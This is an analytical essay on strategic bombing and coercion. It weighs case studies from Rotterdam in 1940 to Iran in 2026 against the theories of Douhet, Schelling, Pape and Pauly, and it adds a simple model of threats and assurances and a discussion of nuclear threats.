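Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. Within three days German tanks had crossed the south of the country and joined the paratroopers at the southern end of Rotterdam's bridges, while Dutch troops still held the city north of the river. On the morning of 14 May the Germans told the garrison commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, to surrender the city or see it destroyed. He sent the ultimatum back because nobody had signed it. A second ultimatum gave him until late afternoon, but the bombers were already on their way, and only some of the crews saw the flares meant to recall them. The rest dropped about 97 tons of bombs on the city centre. The bombs and fires killed about 850 people, by the usual estimate, and left nearly 80,000 homeless.

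Scharroo surrendered Rotterdam that afternoon. The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht, and by evening General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, had ordered nearly all his troops to stop fighting. He said on the radio that he wanted to spare civilians, because other cities would otherwise share Rotterdam's fate.

Of the five cases, Rotterdam comes closest to what Douhet promised. The Dutch surrendered in less than a day, after the Germans had dropped a third of the 300 tons of bombs he had thought necessary for a whole war. But no crowds demanded peace. As Schelling's theory would predict, Winkelman surrendered to save Utrecht, which the Germans had not yet bombed. He had reason to think this would work, since the Germans were about to occupy the city and would gain nothing by burning it.

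Winkelman was also losing the war on the ground. On 13 May the Germans broke the Grebbe Line, the main Dutch defence in the east, and Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers left for London, leaving Winkelman free to surrender when he judged that fighting on was useless. French troops sent to help were falling back, and the Dutch air force had few aircraft left. The army might have held out for some days behind the flooded land that protected the western cities. The threat to Utrecht therefore probably decided the date of the surrender, but it is unlikely to have decided whether the Netherlands would be overrun.

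Winkelman's surrender was also only partial. It did not cover the south-western province of Zeeland, where French forces were still fighting. The bombing made him give up an army that could do little more, but it did not make his government accept German rule. The government stayed in the war for five more years, with its navy, merchant fleet and colonies.

### Tehran, 1988

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By 1982 the Iranians had driven most of the invaders out, but they fought on, hoping to bring down Saddam Hussein. In July 1987 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 598, which demanded a ceasefire and a withdrawal to the international border. Iraq accepted it, but Iran put off a decision.

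At the end of February 1988, Iraq began to fire missiles at Tehran, which had previously been out of range. In seven weeks it fired nearly 190 missiles at Iranian cities, most of them at Tehran. They killed about 2,000 people, and more than a million fled Tehran. On 18 July Iran announced that it accepted the UN ceasefire resolution.

Each warhead carried at most about half a ton of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered less than 100 tons, about as much as one raid on Rotterdam. People fled partly because they feared that the next missiles would carry poison gas, so, as at Utrecht, they were reacting to harm that had not yet happened. Iraq had used gas on the battlefield for years, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it in Halabja.

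The timing makes it doubtful that the missiles forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. The last ones fell in April, but Iran held out for almost three more months. During that time its army collapsed. Iraq retook the Faw peninsula in two days in April and recovered nearly all its other lost territory by July. The American navy sank or crippled several Iranian ships on 18 April, and on 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Some leaders in Tehran took this as a sign that the United States was entering the war.

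Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, explained his decision to accept a ceasefire in a letter to senior officials, which the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani made public in 2006. Khomeini relied on a report from the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who saw no prospect of victory for five years. To win after that, the commander wanted 2,500 tanks, 300 combat aircraft and atomic weapons. Khomeini added that the government had run out of money, and that people were less eager to go to the front now that they knew victory would not come quickly.

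In Pape's terms, the letter is mostly about p(B), the chance of getting what Iran was fighting for. The missiles may have added to the weariness that Khomeini mentioned, but eight years of war and the defeats of that spring would have caused it anyway. Iran also conceded fairly little. It gave up the hope of overthrowing Saddam Hussein but kept its government and pre-war territory.

### Kosovo, 1999

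NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, on 24 March 1999. It wanted President Slobodan Milosevic to withdraw his forces from the Serbian province of Kosovo, stop driving out its Albanian majority and let in an international force. O'Hanlon and Talmadge (2026) write in *After the strike* that NATO needed roughly ten times as many aircraft, and ten times as long, as it had first forecast.

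NATO first bombed air defences and army units, then added bridges, refineries, power stations and businesses belonging to Milosevic's associates. In May, attacks on the power grid cut off electricity, and with it running water, in much of Serbia. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June, and on 9 June his generals signed an agreement on the details of the withdrawal.

The Serbian army had not lost on the battlefield, unlike the Dutch army in 1940 and the Iranian army in 1988. Its troops hid their vehicles in woods and villages, and most left Kosovo in good order. So ordinary denial doesn't explain the outcome well.

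Pape thinks the threat of invasion mattered more than the bombing, which he stresses was limited. By his count, NATO bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians, a modest toll by historical standards. NATO was also attacking new strategic targets less often, especially after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May. Meanwhile, the alliance widened supply roads in Albania, put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and called up tens of thousands of reservists. Pape also quotes Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy, who met Milosevic on 8 June and told the press that NATO had a plan for a ground operation if the peace plan failed.

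Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the best-known reply in *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001). He argued that Milosevic gave in mainly because he expected far heavier bombing of Serbia if he refused. Serbs had held defiant rallies in the first weeks, but by late May they were tired of living without power and water, and Milosevic feared they would blame him. Hosmer gave the threat of invasion less weight because NATO had not decided to invade and would have needed months to prepare.

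Chernomyrdin made his statement five days after Milosevic had accepted the terms, so it can't explain the decision of 3 June, though it may help to explain why Serbia carried out the withdrawal. The troops and the roads are better evidence, but planners thought an invasion would need well over 100,000 soldiers, and NATO's governments had not decided to launch one. Hosmer's account has a similar weakness, because those governments had been quarrelling about targets for weeks and had not decided to flatten Serbia either. Each explanation depends on what Milosevic feared, and he left no candid account of that.

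Two other things changed at the same time. Milosevic had counted on Russia to restrain NATO, but on 2 June Chernomyrdin came to Belgrade with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, to present NATO's demands as a joint plan. Milosevic had lost his protector, much as Japan lost its mediator in August 1945. The terms had also improved. The draft agreement he rejected before the war would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia and provided for a meeting after three years to settle Kosovo's future. The June terms confined the troops to Kosovo, put the province under United Nations authority and left it formally part of Yugoslavia. This fits Allen and Vincent's finding that both mediation and bombing mattered in this war.

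Kosovo is nevertheless the best evidence among these cases that punishment can help. The bombing hurt Serbia's cities much more than its army, and Milosevic gave up a province he had been willing to go to war over. But he gave up only one province, where few Serbs lived, and he expected to stay in power.

### Ukraine's power system since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and since that October it has attacked Ukrainian power stations, substations, heating plants and gas facilities every autumn and winter. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) describes the apparent aim as breaking Ukraine's will to fight. Russia usually says it hits energy sites that supply the Ukrainian military. Arms factories and railways do need electricity, so the campaign is partly denial. But Russia times its attacks for the cold months and strikes heating as well as power, which suggests that it also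 means to hurt civilians.

The damage has been very large. In the spring of 2024 Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of what it had needed at the peak of the previous winter. The attacks are now in their fifth winter:

- On the night of 13 October 2026, missiles and drones significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to figures from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that Global Rift quotes. The head of the grid operator, Ukrenergo, advised households and businesses to get their own sources of power.
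- On 8 November, another 600,000 people lost electricity in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone, as reported in RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.
- In mid-November almost 700,000 families across the country had no power. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, adds that strikes had damaged ten of one company's facilities around the capital in a week, and that Ukraine had shielded only a third of its transformers.
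- In the first three days of December, Russia made more than 40 strikes on the energy system, mostly in regions near the front, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest. Some of them hit repair crews.

h.ua also reports that engineers restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November. Many of these must be the same households losing power several times, since the figure is close to the number of households in the country. It does show how quickly the crews work. For most Ukrainians the attacks mean repeated days of cold and darkness, and far fewer people die in the explosions than died in the bombing of Germany or Japan. The United Nations had verified more than 14,000 civilian deaths from all causes in the war by the end of 2025.

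Polls give some idea of how the bombing has affected opinion. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology has repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether their country should refuse to give up any territory, even if the war lasts longer. In May 2022, before the attacks on the grid, 82 per cent said it should refuse, and in December 2022, two months into the first campaign, 85 per cent did. By December 2024 the figure had fallen to 51 per cent, and 38 per cent were ready to give up some territory.

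Ukrainian support for fighting on held through the first winter of blackouts and declined later, after the 2023 counteroffensive had failed and American military aid had stopped for several months. Both setbacks gave people reason to doubt that the army could win back the lost land. The attacks on the grid may also have worn people down, but the polls can't separate their effect from that of the setbacks.

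Cook (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says He Is Making a ‘Very Big Compromise’ to Putin* that Moscow continues to insist on a peace deal that would legitimise its control of four mainland regions, parts of which Ukraine still holds. Russian forces occupy about a fifth of Ukraine. In late November Zelenskyy offered to freeze the war along the present front line so that more substantial talks could begin.

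This is a real concession for a government that once promised to recover all its territory, but it is not what Russia demands, and Zelenskyy had suggested it before. He has refused to go further. He told a Danish broadcaster that Ukraine had declined an American request to hand over the rest of the Donbas, the eastern industrial region, in return for guarantees similar to NATO membership (YAC News, *Ukraine rejected U.S. demand to surrender Donbas for NATO-like guarantees*, 2026). Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) outlines a reported American plan under which Ukraine would also drop its bid to join NATO, but Kyiv again refused to surrender territory.

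The United States may well be putting more effective pressure on Ukraine than the blackouts are. Cook explains that Ukraine worries about losing American intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles and access to Starshield, a military satellite network. Ukraine's air defences and its attacks on Russia depend on both, so this pressure from a supposed friend works by threatening its military prospects.

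Talks in the United Arab Emirates in November, the first for nine months, made no progress on territory and left an agreement on exchanging prisoners unfinished. After more than four years, Russia's attacks on the grid have not made Ukraine give up the land that Russia's army has failed to take.

### The war on Iran in 2026

Most of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran has not been punishment. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (August 2026) lists air defences, command centres, missile and drone sites, warships and communications among the targets. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bombing on that scale also kills civilians, but the attackers were not using those deaths to bargain.

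The attackers also tried decapitation, killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders in their opening strikes. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, whom observers consider at least as hardline, succeeded him. Just Security judges that the Revolutionary Guards survived as an institution and may have grown stronger. Killing Khamenei also used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining started, and showed the survivors that the regime itself was at stake.

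It was never quite clear what Iran had to do to make the attacks stop. O'Hanlon and Talmadge, writing two days after the war began, called overthrowing the regime an understandable aspiration but "a very high bar". President Trump soon demanded "unconditional surrender". The official military aims were narrower and concerned Iran's missiles, navy, nuclear programme and support for armed groups abroad. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's seaborne oil, and the Americans then had to add reopening it to their demands.

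The clearest attempts at punishment were Trump's threats against Iran's power plants and bridges. One of them could look like a success. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* reports that on 10 June Trump said the United States was close to striking both because Iran was taking too long to agree to a deal. A week later he signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran.

The agreement's terms were far from unconditional surrender. Iran agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium, which would make it harder to use in a weapon. The United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely at once, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls a major concession. The waiver did not end the sanctions permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In Malekafzali's reading, in *The Surprising Reaction Inside Iran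 to Its War Victory* (2026), Iran extracted extraordinary concessions, though Iranians remembered earlier betrayals too well to celebrate much.

The threat may have hurried the signing, but Iran was also getting something valuable in return and had already endured more than three months of bombing and a naval blockade. Later events make it harder to credit the threat. On 6 July Trump again threatened to "finish the job" and hit bridges and energy sites if there was no final deal, though he said he would rather not affect 91 million people. DeCamp (2026) points out in *Trump Threatens To Destroy Iran's Bridges and Energy Infrastructure* that both sides had promised in the memorandum not to threaten or use force against each other.

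AFP's *Trump Threatens to Hit Iran Power Plants Next Week if No Deal* (2026) reports that by mid-July American forces had struck Iran four days in a row and reimposed the blockade of its ports, and that Trump was threatening to hit the power plants the following week. Hilotin took this as a signal that the United States might shift its attacks from military sites to civilian infrastructure (*If no talks, US to hit Iran powerplants, bridges*).

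This time, no permanent deal was in sight when the memorandum expired on 17 August, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a senior Iranian official told Reuters that day that Iran had decided to adopt a "fully offensive" policy. Both sides had broken the truce many times before it expired, and Trump said on 18 August that no talks were under way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump takes hard line as tensions rise over Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

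Much the same threat preceded both a deal in June and a breakdown in July and August. If Iran had signed mainly because it feared for its power plants, it should have been at least as willing to bargain in July, when American aircraft were attacking every day. Perhaps it was less willing because it had learned by then that signing did not stop the threats.

The fighting has since eased. The main American pressure on the population is now the blockade, which had turned back 163 vessels by early December. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* quotes Trump calling it the best blockade in naval history and saying it worked "without even using major force". He argues that it is choking Iran's economy so badly that the United States needs neither a deal nor more bombing.

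Punishment has not made Iran comply. In late November its foreign ministry said that it would "under no circumstances back down". Iran's conditions for peace included an end to the sanctions and the blockade, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. Iran's closure is far from complete, since the American military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months. But tankers were still being attacked that week.

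Iran's one important concession, on uranium, also remains uncertain. Just Security noted in August that nobody had verified where substantial stocks of enriched uranium were or what had become of them. Verification requires inspectors on the ground and can't be done from the air.

The war does not make denial look effective either. The United States has destroyed much of Iran's navy and many of its missile launchers, and it can bomb almost anywhere in the country. But Iran needs only enough mines, small boats and shore-based missiles to deter shipping, and it can replace these cheaply. Pape would probably reply that the Americans had no army on the ground to work with their aircraft, a combination he considers essential in most circumstances.

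Iran has also been running a coercive campaign. By threatening ships and attacking its neighbours, it has harmed countries that depend on Gulf oil, many of which have no part in the war. If Trump's threats led to the uranium concession in June, the same reasoning suggests that the closing of the strait led to the American decision to waive sanctions. The dwindling American stocks of munitions and interceptors that Just Security mentions may also have mattered.

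### What the cases share

| Target | Demand | What it conceded | Pressure other than harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1940 | Surrender | Nearly all of the army surrendered, but the government fought on from London | German breakthrough on the ground |
| Iran, 1988 | Ceasefire and return to the border | Both | Defeats at the front, lack of money, clashes with the American navy |
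| Serbia, 1999 | Withdrawal from Kosovo | Withdrawal, on softer terms than before the war | Possible invasion, loss of Russian support |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Recognition of Russian control over four regions | An offer to freeze the front line | Loss of territory, American pressure to negotiate |
| Iran, 2026 | Variously a new regime, surrender, limits on uranium and an open strait | A promise to dilute uranium, in exchange for a waiver of sanctions | Strikes on leaders and armed forces |

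Bombed civilians did not rise up and force their government to make peace in any of these cases. Serbs did bring down Milosevic, but in October 2000, after he tried to steal an election and more than a year after the bombing had stopped. Where harm to civilians seems to have helped the attacker, it did so by making a decision-maker fear further bombing. Winkelman feared for Utrecht, and Milosevic, if Hosmer is right, feared for the rest of Serbia's cities.

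The three governments or commanders that gave way could also see that they might lose what they were defending even if they kept fighting. German troops were about to overrun the Netherlands, Iraq was winning its battles against Iran, and NATO was assembling an army next to Kosovo. Kosovo is the doubtful case, because nobody knows how seriously Milosevic took that army. By contrast, Ukraine still holds much of the land that Russia wants it to sign away, and no foreign army is advancing on Tehran.

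The demands differed at least as much. Khomeini in 1988 and Milosevic in 1999 could comply and stay in power. Mojtaba Khamenei has less reason to expect that, since his enemies killed his father and talked of overthrowing the regime. This agrees with Horowitz and Reiter's finding that coercion succeeds less often when the attacker demands a change of leadership. In the successes, the target was usually both weaker and facing a more bearable loss, so we can't use these cases to separate the effect of military prospects from the effect of the size of the demand.

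Ukraine and Iran could still give way, since neither war had ended by early December 2026. If Ukraine ceded the rest of the Donbas this winter, Russia would no doubt credit the blackouts. Judging that claim would require knowing whether the front had held, whether the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and what Ukraine had received in return.

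## Why does suffering seldom produce surrender, and would greater destruction change that?

In *Bombing Civilians Doesn't Win Wars* (2026), an essay about American threats against Iran, Ward Wilson writes that he has looked for 27 years for a war between states that one side won solely by killing civilians, and has found none. His test is strict, because he excludes civil wars and wars in which neither side had much to lose, and because attackers nearly always fight the enemy's army as well. But punishing civilians has a poor record on looser tests too. Several mechanisms help explain this, and greater destruction would weaken some and strengthen others.

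### The people who suffer do not decide

A government can lose many civilians and still have an army, a police force and a reason to fight. During the 872-day siege of Leningrad, about a million civilians starved. By Wilson's account, Stalin first used his troops to defend Moscow and destroy a German army at Stalingrad, and relieved Leningrad only when he could spare the forces. Wilson also quotes Kijuro Shidehara, a moderate and retired Japanese foreign minister, who wrote in a letter ten days after the great fire raid on Tokyo that Japan could improve its diplomatic position by fighting on, "even if hundreds of thousands of noncombatants are killed".

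Governments can also use soldiers to suppress civilians who want peace. In 1863, during the American Civil War, crowds rioting against conscription took over much of lower Manhattan. Lincoln sent in troops, some fresh from the battle of Gettysburg, who fired on the crowds and ended the unrest. Wilson contrasts this with Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918, where soldiers and sailors stopped obeying orders.

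In a single besieged town, the people who suffer are closer to those who decide whether to surrender. At Vera Cruz in 1847, after 48 hours of American shelling, the foreign consuls asked General Winfield Scott to let women, children and neutrals leave. Schelling recounts that Scott refused because he was counting on pressure from inside the city to help force its surrender, and the city did surrender. A national government in a distant capital feels much less of this pressure, though it may still fear a future revolt, as Japan's leaders did in 1945.

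### Surrender may look worse than war

Schelling observed that coercion requires a concession that is less bad for the target than the pain it would avoid. In much of ancient warfare the losers could not expect such a concession to exist, because the victors killed the men and sold the women and children. Modern populations can usually expect to survive a surrender, but their leaders may lose office, stand trial or die. Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion succeeds less often when the attacker demands a change of leadership. This is the best statistical evidence that leaders resist because of what surrender could mean for them, though it comes from only 53 attempts.

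Leaders compare surrender with the alternatives they have. Denmark submitted to Germany in 1940 under threat of violence and, by European standards, came through the war almost unharmed. Its king and government stayed in place for the first years of the occupation, so they lost less by yielding than leaders whom the Germans meant to remove at once would have. Suzuki feared what the Americans might do to the emperor, but by 13 August 1945 he feared a Soviet occupation more.

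### People adapt and leave

Shidehara also predicted that the Japanese would gradually get used to daily bombing and become more united. They did adapt, but they did not become more united. Millions left the cities, which put them out of reach of the next raid, and those who stayed found ways to carry on. In Germany, too, morale fell under moderate bombing and then levelled off, and postwar interviews there suggest that anger at the attacker matters less than Wilson thinks.

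Adaptation takes time and resources. Evacuees need food and shelter, repair crews need spare parts, and a country may run short of all of these. Dispersal therefore protects people better from explosions and fire than from a blockade.

### Damage already done

Surrendering cannot save a city that has already burned, so only the threat of further harm gives a government a reason to yield. Wilson describes how the Mongols invaded the Khwarazmian Empire, in what is now Iran, Afghanistan and neighbouring countries, in 1219. They completely destroyed as many as six cities, but the war ended only in 1221, when they defeated the empire's last army on the banks of the Indus. In 1631 Catholic troops burned Magdeburg and killed tens of thousands of its people. The massacre brought more Protestant soldiers into the Thirty Years War, which went on for another 17 years.

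Yet past destruction can make a threat believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling describes an attacker who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves. Nobody believes the threat until the bomb goes off, "and by then the damage is done". A smaller attack can avoid this problem. Suppose a country has 1,000 to lose and its government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker will destroy it all, an expected loss of 100. A first raid destroys 200 and convinces the government that the chance is 90 per cent, which raises the expected future loss to 0.9 × 800 = 720. After three more raids of the same size, only 200 is left and the expected loss has dropped to 180. The attacker would have done best to stop after the first raid and bargain.

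Conventional bombing seldom destroys so much that little is left to threaten, but an attacker with much more powerful weapons could do that in a day and so lose its leverage.

### When yielding brings no safety

A target also has to believe that yielding will protect it. According to Schelling, "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". A guard who says "one more step and I shoot" is also saying that he will not shoot if the intruder stops, and an intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

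Pape's decision rule leaves this out because it counts only the costs of resisting. It is easy to add, using two probabilities:

- p is the chance that the attacker strikes after the target refuses.
- q is the chance that the attacker strikes after the target yields.

If the target refuses, it can expect B·p(B) − C·p. If it yields, it gives up the benefit but may still be struck, so it can expect −C·q. Yielding is therefore better when

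C·(p − q) > B·p(B)

The left side is the pressure to yield. The whole cost C matters only in proportion to the difference that yielding makes to the risk. In this table, the benefit side, B·p(B), is always 50:

| Cost of a strike (C) | Risk after refusing (p) | Risk after yielding (q) | Pressure, C·(p − q) | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 100 | Yields |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 20 | Resists |
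| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 40 | Resists |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 20 | Resists |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 200 | Yields |

In the first two rows, the threatened harm is equally severe and equally likto be carried out, but the target resists in the second because yielding removes only a fifth of the risk. In the fourth row, the attacker has doubled the credibility of its threat but gained nothing, because the target now also thinks the attacker is more likely to strike after getting what it wants. If q were higher than p, for example because yielding meant giving up the weapons that had deterred the attacker, the pressure would be negative and the threat would be a reason to resist.

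The last row shows that a large enough threat can make up for poor assurance. When the threatened harm is 2,000, the target yields only if q is below 0.025, half the risk of punishment if it refuses. When the harm is 20,000, it yields as long as q is below 0.0475. But q must always be lower than p, however large the harm. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) also concludes, without using algebra, that targets accept a greater risk of being punished anyway when the threatened punishment is worse, but always need some assurance.

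Pauly's main argument is that threats and assurances work against each other, which he calls the assurance dilemma. An attacker makes its threat more credible by building up its forces, recruiting allies and showing that it is willing to hurt people. These steps also make it harder to believe that the attacker will stop. This may help explain why powerful states so often fail at coercion. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book, reports that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count.

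An attacker may strike a target that has complied because it wants to weaken an enemy or frighten others. In 1975 Henry Kissinger urged air strikes on Cambodia even after it had released the crew of an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. The attacker may also have other demands, or learn something from the concession that leads it to ask for more. Or it may not control its allies. In 1757 the French agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave, but Native warriors allied to the French attacked the retreating column.

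The clearest evidence that targets think this way comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, but its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the economic sanctions. In recordings that American forces captured after 2003, Saddam Hussein tells his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He saw p and q as almost equal, and he stopped cooperating.

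In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion, Pauly applies the argument to Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil. When Japan's ambassador offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions. The ambassador offered more in early September, but the United States refused and ended the talks. Roosevelt reopened them in November and then made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and chose a war they knew they would probably lose. This case is harder to interpret, because the American terms would have required Japan to give up a good deal even if Roosevelt had kept his word, and its government was already determined to expand. Pauly says that no theory of coercion fully explains the war.

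The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack is a simpler example. It locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The hackers gave victims little reason to think that paying would get their files back, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some victims may have had backups, but experts and victims also warned at the time that paying might not work.

Assurance need not be perfect for a government to accept a deal. In 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was bargaining with the United States and Britain over his nuclear programme. Pauly found that the American invasion of Iraq made Qaddafi ask for more assurance instead of giving in. He eventually accepted a deal, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. Iran still signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers four years after his overthrow, so one broken promise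 did not make assurance impossible. The United States later withdrew from that agreement too.

Written promises can also fail when nobody enforces them. Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and in 1994 the other signatories promised to respect its borders and not use force against it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* notes that the agreement set no penalty for breaking this promise. Ukraine could only appeal to the UN Security Council, where every other signatory had a veto. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

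Pauly's main cases are about sanctions and military threats over nuclear programmes, not the bombing of cities, so they are better evidence of how targets reason than of how often bombing fails for lack of assurance. Still, there is good reason to expect assurance to be harder to give under bombardment. Schelling noted that an attacker who demands a retreat of a mile can't easily prove that it won't demand a second mile. Good faith is easier to prove when the aim is only to deter, because the attacker proves it every day that it holds its fire. An air force that can destroy a city today can also destroy it after the surrender, when the defenders may have given up their means of hitting back.

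### Pape's exception for nuclear weapons

Pape thinks that punishment rarely if ever works with conventional weapons, but he makes an exception for nuclear ones. He argues that they threaten more harm than any state can accept, so "perfect credibility is not required", and even a small chance of nuclear war can press a government to make concessions.

The first row of the table shows why. A 5 per cent chance of losing 2,000 is an expected loss of 100, which outweighs a benefit of 50 if yielding removes the risk. Conventional bombing causes a certain loss of 40, which is less than the benefit.

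Greater destruction also weakens some of the mechanisms that protect governments from pressure. When an attack could destroy the whole capital, leaders can't count on surviving, so they share the danger with civilians. If the war lasts only a few hours, people have no time to adapt to bombing or leave the cities. Schelling thought speed was the most important thing about nuclear weapons, because the Allies could in principle have killed most of Japan's population in 1945 without them, given enough time. Nuclear weapons also let an attacker do this damage without first defeating the enemy's army.

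But rapid destruction leaves the target little time to surrender. Schelling warned that a target cannot comply with a threat that allows too little time, and people imagine nuclear wars ending when the weapons run out, not when one side accepts terms. A larger bomb also doesn't make its owner's promises more believable.

The exception is narrower if the target can retaliate. When both sides have nuclear weapons, both fear escalation, so Pape expects attempts at nuclear coercion to be rare. He expects the outcome to depend on which side cares more about the dispute, and usually to be a return to the pre-crisis situation.

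In *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Wilson rejects the reasoning behind the exception. He asks why threatening to destroy cities should work when destroying them has rarely affected the outcome of a war. *Nuclear Myth-Busting* (2009), a reply, accepts his point about past attacks on cities but argues that he should have asked whether threats work. This is a good answer, because the governments that most fear such attacks may yield before they happen. The Mongols and the Second World War bombers also destroyed cities one at a time, so their campaigns are a poor guide to how a government would respond if it might lose all its cities in an afternoon. Wilson's history still counts against the idea that leaders will give up an important war simply to spare civilians.

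### The record of nuclear threats

Statistical studies disagree about whether having nuclear weapons helps a state to get its way. According to Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state was more likely to prevail in an international crisis if it alone had nuclear weapons, and Matthew Kroenig found that when both sides had them, the side with the superior arsenal was more likely to prevail. But in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann analysed more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to get concessions, and found that threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to work than those by other states. Their later book gives success rates of 20 per cent for nuclear-armed states and 32 per cent for others, according to the Arms Control Association's review, *The Limited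 Power of Nuclear Threats*. When only the state making the demand had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent.

These percentages are weaker evidence about large-scale threats than they seem. Downes and Glaser found that only 6 of the 50 demands by nuclear-armed states in this data came with a nuclear threat, and such threats were similarly rare in the crises counted in the other two studies. The remaining cases test whether nuclear weapons help a state to bargain even if it never mentions them, an idea Sechser and Fuhrmann discuss in their chapter *Standoffs*. Stronger states may also ask for more, which success rates don't measure. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the hypothetical example of strong states that demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute and weak ones that demand 30 per cent. If both succeed half the time, the strong states gain three times as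 much.

Downes and Glaser found only ten actual nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to change a target's behaviour. They count three as successful: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China during a border crisis in 1969.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in 2026, keeps an earlier version's explanation for the mixed record, which is that results depend on whether the target expected the threat. A government that expects a nuclear threat and enters the dispute anyway is probably determined, so the attacker's nuclear strength does not predict the result. If the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, the target has to reconsider, and a large nuclear advantage should help the attacker. The theory is sensible, but ten threats are too few to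 test it well.

Downes and Glaser's list also weakens Pape's evidence. Pape counted Japan, Korea in 1953, Suez in 1956 and Cuba as cases of successful nuclear coercion. Downes and Glaser found no nuclear threat to China in 1953, and they think Britain and France very likely left Suez for reasons other than a nuclear threat. The bomb's role in Japan's surrender is still disputed.

That leaves Cuba, where the Soviet Union had to remove missiles it had just delivered. President Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Drawing on research in Soviet archives, Pauly argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would have settled for the promise not to invade alone. So the best example of successful nuclear pressure combined a terrible threat with a limited demand and a believable assurance. Similarly, China only had to return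 to border talks in 1969.

Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine are a more recent case. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) mentions a 257-page German index of Russian statements related to nuclear threats, and international responses to them, that runs only to June 2023. The threats have not made Ukraine hand over the land Russia wants, but they are an imperfect test of Pape's exception because Russia was also trying to deter Western governments from intervening, and may have had some success.

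### When the demand is itself ruinous

Pape's exception works in the example above because the target gives up only the benefit of resisting. Suppose yielding also costs it D, which might stand for the loss of its government, its defences or its independence. Even if the attacker is certain to keep its promise, so that q = 0, the target now yields only if

C·p > 50 + D

A 5 per cent risk of losing 2,000 puts a pressure of 100 on the target. If D is 100, the target yields only to a pressure above 150, so it resists. If the attacker can threaten a loss of 20,000 at the same risk, the pressure rises to 1,000 and the target yields. Greater destruction can therefore help to win a large concession, provided the target would lose much less by conceding than it would in the attack.

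A more destructive threat stops helping the attacker if the demand grows with it. If the target would lose as much by yielding as in the attack, even a certain attack gives it no reason to comply. As Pauly writes, "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." If the target would lose half as much by yielding, it must think an attack more likely than not, so a 5 per cent risk is never enough, whether C is 2,000 or 2 million.

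This is why Schelling contrasted unconditional surrender with "unconditional extermination", in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces. Japan and Italy were losing, but they could still inflict losses on the Allies, so both sides could gain by ending the war if they agreed on terms. The Americans also wanted a Japanese government that could order its soldiers on distant islands to lay down their arms. An enemy that means to exterminate a population cannot offer it terms that would benefit both sides.

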